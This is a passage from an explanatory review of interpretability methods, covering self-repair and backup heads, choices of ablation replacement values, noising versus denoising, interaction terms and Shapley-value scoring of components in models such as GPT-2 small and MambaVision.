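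Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which are another way to pass information between parts of the image. They replaced a block's output with its average, which amounts to adding a vector, the average minus the actual output, to the residual stream. For the control, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled, so that (3, −1, 0) might become (0, 3, −1). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it has no systematic relation to what the block computed.

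In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation of a single block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled control for the same block lowered it by an average of 1.29 points over ten shuffles. This block would rank as the most important in an ordinary ablation study, but a meaningless disturbance of the same size did at least as much harm. Across all 12 blocks, real ablations and controls differed by an average of only 0.016 points. Flipping the signs of random entries instead of shuffling them gave a similar result.

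The control can detect the effect of lost content when that content matters. In two attention-only image models, real ablations did more damage than their controls, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. MambaVision differs partly because removing one of its blocks does so little damage overall, averaging 0.34 points in the smallest model, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T. Relative to total damage, the effect of lost content in the smallest MambaVision model was similar to that in Swin-T and much smaller than in DeiT-Small. MambaVision is therefore unusually robust to losing one block, but Kousar and Zia don't conclude that its blocks compute nothing useful.

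Removing all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. A control shuffled the vectors in the same way across each stage of the network, which preserves how closely their directions align. It lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum of its own separate drops. Size and alignment therefore explain some of the extra damage but not most of it. The network can cope with losing what one block computes as long as similar blocks remain.

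Kousar and Zia measured accuracy rather than the responses of later blocks, so their results don't show whether those blocks changed or were already doing the same work. They also don't show how often fragile positions distort scores in language models. But the control would be easy to apply to these models, and Kousar and Zia suggest that automated searches such as ACDC use it before discarding a component.

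### Does partial repair change which components count as important?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it might seem, because a researcher only needs to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose four components have direct effects of 4, 2, 0.05 and 0.02, and the researcher keeps those with an ablation score above 0.3. If the model makes up for 70% of each loss, the scores fall to 1.2, 0.6, 0.015 and 0.006, but the first two still pass.

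McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated searches to retain some signal, because compensation is usually incomplete. In Pythia-12B, about two thirds of the loss still reached the margin, which a researcher could easily notice.

But the argument holds only if repair is incomplete and fairly even across components. If the model made up for 90% of the second component's effect, its score would be 0.2 and it would fail the test, even though it writes forty times as much towards the answer as the third. If repair reaches 100% or more, a component's score is zero or negative, however important the component is. In the three smallest Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together wrote about 0.8 towards the right name, and the margin rose. Someone who judged these heads by their joint ablation score would conclude that they slightly oppose the answer.

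Self-repair can also shrink the gap in ablation scores that the argument relies on. In Gong and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2 small, the average name mover wrote about 12 times as much towards "Mary" as the average backup, but its ablation score was only about twice as high. The name movers still rank higher on average, but with the smaller gap, a slightly different threshold could include or exclude heads from either group.

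Rushing and Nanda note that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can move borderline components in or out of a circuit. These exceptions to the usual incomplete repair matter because researchers usually look for circuits on such narrow sets, like the Mary and John sentences, so results on ordinary text give little assurance about those tasks.

However, a low ablation score for an important group of heads doesn't always mean that the model repaired the damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested induction heads, which help models continue repeated sequences. Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction attention in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain on repeated random tokens. The paper describes the smallest losses, in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%), as extreme cases of compensation.

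But many other heads may already have been doing the same job in the intact model, in which case nothing needed to change after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda say that, anecdotally, models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads. Either way, the low scores would be misleading, because a search based on them could miss the five heads that show the behaviour most clearly.

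## Do backups switch on, or was the response there all along?

In GPT-2 small, the eight backup heads write about three times as much towards "Mary" after the name movers are ablated. There are three accounts of why. On the *recruitment* account, a backup does nothing until a failure switches it on. On the *iterative inference* account, later layers do whatever earlier layers have left undone, so a backup copies the name only if nothing before it has. On the *fixed-response* account, a backup's output always changes with the name movers' output at the same rate, and an ablation only moves it to another point on the same line.

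Ablation doesn't change a model's weights, so in a loose sense every response was there all along. The disagreement is over whether a backup already reacts to ordinary variation in the earlier component or only to its loss.

### Work left undone

Rushing and Nanda propose iterative inference as a speculative explanation of self-repair. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final output, and each layer reduces the error in it. In the name task, an early component would write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to respond to this signal would copy the name, and probably also write a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablated that head, the first signal would stay in the stream and the second would never appear, so a later head would copy the name.

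Some evidence supports this. On more general text, backup heads sometimes copy names in the intact model, so they aren't reserved for emergencies. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. (This amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, which is a much larger disturbance than removing three heads.)

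Researchers also looked for the "done" signal by adding a head's output back into its own input. If the output carries such a signal, the head should write less. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium wrote less in proportion to the amount added, but other heads wrote more, and some showed a mixture of both.

The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Models don't seem to repair the loss of previous token heads or induction heads. The S-inhibition heads belong to a circuit with several stages, which later layers couldn't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and others are too complex for several heads to share. The hypothesis is hard to refute without a way to tell in advance which tasks these are.

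### A response with a fixed slope

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue for the fixed-response account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026. They vary the strength of the signal a component carries, rather than removing the component, and measure how later units respond.

They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would differ from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They used only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, 478 to 598 per model. In each model, one or two MLP neurons strongly influenced the verdict. Replacing the values of these *core* neurons with their values on the partner statement cut the model's margin by 53 to 57%.

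Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation to

m + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 its value is the same for both statements, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value, which reverses the signal.

At each strength, they measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the same λ, and recorded how far the margin fell. Within the range from +1 to −1, they found that

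contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is the rate at which the unit responds to the core. The unit offsets the core's signal if γ is negative and reinforces it if γ is positive.

Suppose a unit has own = 1 and γ = −1. In the intact model, its own +1 and the −1 due to the core cancel out, so it contributes 0. At λ = 0, the −1 disappears and the unit contributes 1. Its response never changed, but someone who measured only those two points would conclude that the unit was dormant and that the ablation switched it on.

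A unit with a negative slope can also oppose the answer in the intact model if γ outweighs "own". In Gemma, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42, but raised it by 0.47 when the core was reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units before any intervention, using only the weights to find ones that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Of the 81 units that come after a core neuron, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the core's signal and 16 reinforcing it. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The base models, before instruction tuning, showed the same kind of response.

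### Straight line or switch

A single ablation can't distinguish a unit that responds with a fixed slope from one that switches on. The table compares the unit from the example with one that contributes nothing until λ falls below ¼ and then contributes 1.

| λ | Fixed slope (1 − λ) | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −½ | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

The two units give the same output in the intact model and at the neutral point, but differ at half strength, which affects what an ablation score means. Suppose the core itself adds 1.5λ to the margin. With either unit present, setting λ to 0 lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1. But weakening the core slightly, from λ = 1 to 0.9, lowers the margin by 0.05 with the fixed slope and by 0.15 with the switch. The core therefore matters three times as much in ordinary use in the model with the switch, although its ablation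 score is the same in both.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at +1, 0 and −1, and only then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a unit's range. A line fitted to the switch in the table would be off by 42% of its range at +½. This is evidence against an abrupt switch of that kind in most of these units.

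Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the new measurements with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. The curvature was small within the tested range, but beyond λ = −1 the response levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

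The new measurements are averages over hundreds of statements, which could also hide switches. If a unit switched on at a different strength for each statement, with the strengths spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average would be a straight line even though the unit never responded gradually. Ruling this out would require separate curves for individual statements, measured at several strengths between +1 and 0 instead of one. Another test would compare intact runs in which the core's signal happens to be strong with those in which it is weak. A unit with a fixed slope should contribute different amounts in the two cases, while a dormant unit should contribute nothing in either.

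The weights provide some further support. Units whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. But alignment correlates about as strongly with a unit's contribution in the intact model, and a unit that switches on would also need a connection to the core.

### The same test on the name movers

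Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names are swapped. They varied the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in the two later layers.

| Head | Class | Slope γ | Fits the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
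| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, slope unclear |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, slope unclear |

Head 11.6 isn't among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. All seven heads that fit the law have negative slopes, and the slope of head 10.7 is about three times the combined slopes of the five backups that fit. Most of the measured response is therefore weaker copy suppression. Head 10.0 also contributes less when the other two name movers carry a stronger signal, so it behaves a little like a backup itself. This is expected if later heads do what earlier ones leave undone.

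Head 11.10 has a curved response because it reacts to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, and the share of variance explained by a straight line rose from 41% to 97%.

Head 10.6 is harder to explain because its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, yet barely changed when Ahmad and colleagues varied them. The type of intervention may explain the difference, since exchanging the names changes which name 9.6 and 9.9 copy but not whether they copy one. A head that responds only to whether some name has been copied would have a slope near zero in this test but still react when the name movers are removed. This is plausible because McDougall and colleagues found that most backups barely reacted to the part of the name movers' output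 that directly represents "Mary". If so, γ doesn't capture part of what makes these heads backups.

The results for the weaker heads also depend on including the intact run in the fit. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and an earlier head that the intervention can't affect appeared to have one.

### How widely the account applies

The main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, with the verdict read from one position. The units all have readable links to words about truth, so the 52-to-16 ratio doesn't indicate how common opposition is among other units. The evidence from GPT-2 small covers a second task, but only ten heads. Ahmad and colleagues say their work doesn't rule out "genuine gating", where a component barely responds in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

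The evidence largely rules out normalisation as the cause of the measured changes. A smaller normalisation divisor can enlarge a unit's contribution but can't turn it from opposition into support, and the Gemma neuron's contribution did change that way. In three example units, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change.

The 4.5% is a share of the change in one later unit's contribution, so it doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, which is a share of the removed head's direct effect. The interventions also differ, since removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues expect normalisation to matter more for ordinary ablations and recommend controlling for it there.

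### Where zero, mean and resample ablation land

Any replacement value for a core neuron corresponds to some λ. If the replacement is v, then

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. The last column of the table gives the later unit's contribution when own = 1 and γ = −1.

| Replacement on the true statement | Value | λ | Later unit's contribution |
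|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| Mean over both statements | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 3, if the line extends that far |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal here, and resampling either changes nothing or reverses it completely. A researcher who used only one of these methods could report that the later unit contributes 0, 1, 2 or 3 after the ablation.

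Even mean ablation isn't neutral on every pair. If a pair's activations are 5.2 and 4.8 and the dataset average is 4, λ is −5. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation was close to neutral for the median pair, but λ was outside the range −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9.

Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that such differences explain why the results of circuit searches depend on the type of ablation, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the example, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. Any constant gives opposite values of λ on the two statements in a pair, so the average λ over a balanced set of pairs is 0. If every response followed its line, the average contribution of a later unit would be the same for every constant. Differences in the averages must come from responses that don't follow their lines, or from other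 damage that the replacement causes.

A head's output also has many dimensions, while λ has only one. A vector of zeros may not lie on the line between the head's outputs on the two sentences, so replacing the output with zeros can disturb the model in ways that λ doesn't measure.

### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components need. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. An importance score should measure deletion only. Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

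a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

In theory, no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, draws its replacements at random, so its expected damage is an average over the damage from many constants, and the best constant can't do more damage than that average. The best constant also removes all the information about the input, so any extra damage from another such method must come from spoofing.

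Li and Janson tested this on the name task with the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with unrelated names. This method keeps most of the input consistent but needs a suitable altered prompt for every input.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
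|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this argument, spoofing causes about two thirds of the damage when the median component is mean-ablated, and almost nine tenths when it is zero-ablated.

Optimal ablation doesn't correct for self-repair, because Li and Janson define importance by how well the model could perform without the component, including any help from backups. If a backup replaces a name mover perfectly, the name mover's score is zero. The search could even settle on a constant because it makes other components compensate more. The method handles negative components better than performance-based scores do, because it measures distance from the intact model's predictions. Removing a head that suppresses the answer therefore counts as damage even if the margin rises.

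### Effects on circuit scores

The choice of replacement can matter even more for a whole circuit, because testing one means replacing everything outside it at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection or a whole path
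- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The seven earlier studies they compared each made a different set of choices. For instance, Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole outputs.

Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on how the ablation is done. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. For example, mean ablation over sentences of one type preserves their shared grammar, while zero ablation removes it, so the same circuit has to do more.

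Later studies found that the choice of replacement values sometimes had large effects. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing Python documentation, normally replacing connections outside the circuit with their values from a corrupted prompt. With averages instead, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits seemed to be more sensitive to this change when a larger share of connections was replaced.

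The replacement also affects the search for backups in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their separate ablation scores. A backup ranked above another head about 60% of the time with zero ablation and 75% with mean ablation, compared with 50% by chance.

In other cases, the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a model that had learned from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. When the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the model returned to ordinary addition on every test prompt, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values tailored to each prompt.

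*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a compromise. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching did, but a stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant part with any value it takes on ordinary text. In early results, this test was much harder to pass.

Some researchers now check their results with more than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation but repeats the main experiments with averages in place of zeros. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares removing a fixed set of heads with patching the same heads in both directions. This comparison shows how much of a reported effect depends on what replaces the heads' output.

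## Why can a score taken one component at a time miss a backup?

Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two components, A and B, is working, and 0 if neither is. Removing one changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who ablated one component at a time would score both at zero and look elsewhere for the source of the output. A better replacement value wouldn't help, because B still works after any replacement that stops A from working.

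### OR, AND and addition

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, every input has to be present. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. They built a toy model of each gate, in which two attention heads write fixed numbers and a simple function turns their sum x into the output:

OR: output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

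AND: output = max(0, x − 1)

ADDER: output = max(0, x)

The heads write 1 each in the OR and AND models, and 1 and 1.5 in the ADDER model. An ablated head writes 0.

| Gate | Output with both heads | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing both | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising removes one head from the working model, and denoising restores one head when both are missing. Noising finds both heads of the AND gate and neither head of the OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and either method finds both heads of the ADDER gate. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described the OR and AND cases, and Chen and colleagues worked out what those cases imply for automated searches.

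Most of these searches use noising, but they differ in how many OR heads they find. ACDC permanently removes a connection if removing it does little damage. It drops the first OR head it tests and keeps the second, because removing the only remaining head does damage of 1. Which head it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. A trained mask also keeps one of the two, depending on its starting values. A gradient estimate finds neither, because x is 2 when both heads are working and the OR function is flat there.

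Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains just one input to each OR gate, because a circuit with a single OR head gives the full output of 1. A search that rewards both faithfulness and small size therefore scores a circuit higher when it leaves out the backups.

To fix this, they search with both noising and denoising and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They checked the labels on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring the change in the output. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from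 heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

The labels depend on the cut-off used in each search. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising results and be mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of connections from each search. They acknowledge that the advantage of combining the searches is hard to demonstrate, because the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone. But removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as one would expect if the combined circuit included more of the backups.

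### A backup that restoring doesn't reveal

Denoising finds both heads of the toy OR gate because each writes its full output even while the other is working. A real backup may write less while the other head is working. Suppose head A writes 1 and head B writes 1 minus A's output, so B writes 0 in the intact model. Ablating A raises B to 1, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Ablating B also changes nothing, and ablating both lowers the model's output to 0, just as in the OR gate.

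Denoising copies a component's value from the clean run. B's value there is 0, so restoring B in a damaged run has no effect, whereas restoring A brings the output back to 1. Neither direction of patching therefore identifies B. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which fits the effect of removing them but not always the effect of restoring them. The backups in GPT-2 small fall between an OR gate and B, because they write about a third as much in the intact model as they do without the name movers.

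### Measuring what single effects leave out

The *interaction* of two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Here an effect is the drop in output after a removal, and the interaction is the effect of removing two components together minus the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven name movers and backups from GPT-2 small, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate effects, so almost half of the joint damage came from interactions.

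The sign of the interaction has the opposite meaning for components that oppose the answer. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, removing both negative name movers raised the margin by 0.29 more than the sum of the rises from removing each one alone. The interaction is therefore −0.29, negative as in an AND gate, even though these heads compensate for each other.

Pairs may not be enough either. If any one of three components can produce the output, removing one or two of them has no effect and removing all three costs 1. Every pair then has an interaction of 0. The definition extends to a set T of any size by adding and subtracting the effects of all its subsets:

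interaction(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · effect(R), summed over all subsets R of T

For the three-way OR, the interaction is 1 for the full set of three and 0 for every smaller set. The effect of removing any set is the sum of the interactions of all the subsets within it, including the effect of removing each component alone. The number of terms grows quickly. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

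Gong and colleagues prove that two measurements can replace much of this counting. One measures a component's ablation effect in the intact model, and the other measures it again after removing some set S. The difference equals the sum of all the interactions that link the component to members of S. In the three-way OR, removing C costs 0 at first and 1 once A and B are gone, and that difference of 1 is the three-way interaction. The researcher gets only the total, in which positive and negative terms can cancel, and has to choose S in advance. (Their co-ablation score builds on this comparison.)

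### A backup identical to an irrelevant component

Gong and colleagues also show that a backup can be indistinguishable from a component that does nothing, at least for a large class of scores. Their construction has a primary path, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 when the primary path is present and 0 when it is missing. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The model's logits are

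z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where w is the vector of logits that the primary path supplies and z₀ is everything else. The activation of n doesn't appear in the formula.

The bracket equals 1 when q is 1, whatever the value of b. When q is 0, it equals b, so the backup supplies exactly what the primary path used to supply.

| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant component n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
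| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it from the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it once the primary path is gone | w | 0 |

Any score that depends only on the first three rows gives b and n the same rank. Single ablation and standard gradient-based attribution are both scores of this kind, and more data or a cleverer formula would not separate the two components.

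The proof shows that such a case can exist, but not how common it is. It uses one input, zero ablation and a perfectly dormant backup. If the primary path supplied only 90% of the signal (q = 0.9), removing b would have an effect of 0.1w, and the two components would no longer have the same score. The backups in GPT-2 small have small but measurable effects in the intact model, so single-component scores can detect some of their importance.

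The proof also leaves out other kinds of evidence. Denoising distinguishes the two components, because restoring b when everything else is missing recovers w, while restoring n recovers nothing. Measuring two components together in the intact model also distinguishes them, since the gradient for b is (1 − q)·w, which is zero at q = 1 but grows as soon as q falls slightly. A head's attention can also reveal that it is a backup. In GPT-2 small, the backups already attend to "Mary" far more than most heads do. The scores therefore miss backups because they record only each component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect, not because they use the intact model.

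### Interactions inside ordinary patching scores

A researcher who patches one component at a time still measures an interaction without meaning to. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions of patching are related by

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

This interaction is between the component and everything that goes around it in the residual stream. It is the amount by which the component matters more when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt than when it is processing the corrupted one. For one head of the OR gate the equation reads 0 = 1 − 1, and for one head of the AND gate 1 = 0 + 1. (The signs are opposite to those of the joint-removal interaction, which is positive for OR and negative for AND.)

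They measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 Mary and John sentences, each paired with a sentence about three unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 in the unrelated-names run raised the margin by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in the normal run lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction of −2.281 cancelled almost nine tenths of the effect. The two directions also produced very different rankings of the 144 heads:

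| Heads | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 1 | 12 |
| The 4 backups that behave most like name movers | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 |
| The 9 duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 |

Keeping only the 26 heads that score highest under noising could drop some of the backups, while choosing the 26 by denoising would drop all but one of the heads that detect the repeated name. Those early heads behave like inputs to an AND gate, because what they detect is useless unless later heads act on it.

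The size of the interaction depends on how much changing the prompt alters the component, how much it alters everything else, and how curved the later computation is. If the later computation is linear over that range, the interaction is zero. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.919 when the two names in the Mary and John sentences were swapped, and 0.509 with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

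Choosing very similar prompts therefore makes the two directions agree, but it can also hide part of the circuit. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26. Artificial test models can also hide the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers compiled from programs, which researchers use as benchmarks because the correct circuits are known. In 99 of them, the interactions were practically zero, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained model.

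### Which heads back up which

A head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole doesn't show which components it interacts with. All four backups that resemble name movers have negative interactions, but that doesn't establish that they and the name movers stand in for each other. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) mattered about as much as before. This is less surprising for 9.0, because the model's layout prevents it from reading the output of any name mover.

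Other backups did respond when the name movers were removed. The effect of ablating head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 changed from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). These two also had the steepest slopes of the listed backups when Ahmad and colleagues varied the name movers' signal, so they responded strongly to two quite different interventions. The name "backup name mover" therefore covers both heads that react strongly to losing the name movers and heads that barely react.

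Interactions between large groups can even reverse a group's apparent role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the heads into the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit and the 118 outside it:

| Heads ablated | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit. The other heads raise the margin by 1.44 while the circuit is working, but lower it by about 1.08 when the circuit is removed. A faithfulness test ablates the other heads only while the circuit is working, so it can't detect this reversal.

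### Sharing the credit equally

A *Shapley value* combines a component's effects in many different states into one number. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to parts of image-recognition networks. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the components in S are working. The value of component i is

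φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other n − 1 components, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. An equivalent procedure is to switch the components on in a random order, record how much each one adds when its turn comes, and average over all the orders.

In the OR gate, whichever head comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each head comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. In general, two components that are interchangeable in every subset get the same Shapley value, and a component that never changes the output gets 0. In Gong and colleagues' construction, the primary path and the backup would each get half the credit and n would get none, so Shapley values distinguish the backup from n, while intact-model scores do not.

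The exact calculation requires measuring performance with every subset of components. For 144 heads that is about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers sample random orders of the components instead. Ghorbani and Zou further reduced the number of measurements by skipping networks with too many parts missing to work at all and by concentrating on components near the cutoff for the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters (the image-model counterpart of neurons), plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while their method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

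Their scores did identify parts that matter together. Removing the ten highest-scoring of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. They didn't test language models.

### What the average conceals

The heads of an AND gate also get ½ each, because whichever head is added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Two additive heads that each contribute ½ get the same values. A researcher therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ whether removing that head would eliminate none, half or all of the output. The value also shrinks as the number of backups grows. If any one of ten components is enough to produce the output, each gets only 0.1.

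Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, keep three numbers in place of the average. For each component, they find the smallest gain it brings in any state of the others, the gain it brings on its own and the largest gain it brings in any state. They then define

unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

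| Each head in | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND gate | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of two halves | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Scores for pairs of components can likewise miss or misrepresent an effect that depends on three components together. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a system with three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair in this system. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ¼ or −¼, which look like pairwise effects that don't exist. Aghilar and colleagues note that their proof covers only this minimal system and doesn't show that pair scores fail in every system.

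They report that their three numbers distinguish redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs in the name circuit of GPT-2 small. Name mover 9.6 had a negative unique value, so adding it made the prediction worse in at least one state of the other heads. An average over those states would have combined that harm with the head's benefit in others.

The method still takes a lot of compute, since it needs the same 2ⁿ subsets. The experiment on GPT-2 small used only ten components so that all 1,024 subsets could be tested. A sample of subsets may miss the worst state, and the unique value is then too high. Even when every subset is tested, the method relies on extremes, so one strange combination of ablations that never arises in normal use can determine a component's unique or synergistic value.

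### What "important" means when either part is enough

A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if restoring it brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. Either head of an OR gate can produce the behaviour alone, so each is sufficient but not necessary. An AND gate needs both heads, so each is necessary but not sufficient. The same is true of heads whose outputs add together, if the behaviour requires the full sum. If half the sum is enough, each of two equal heads is sufficient and neither is necessary.

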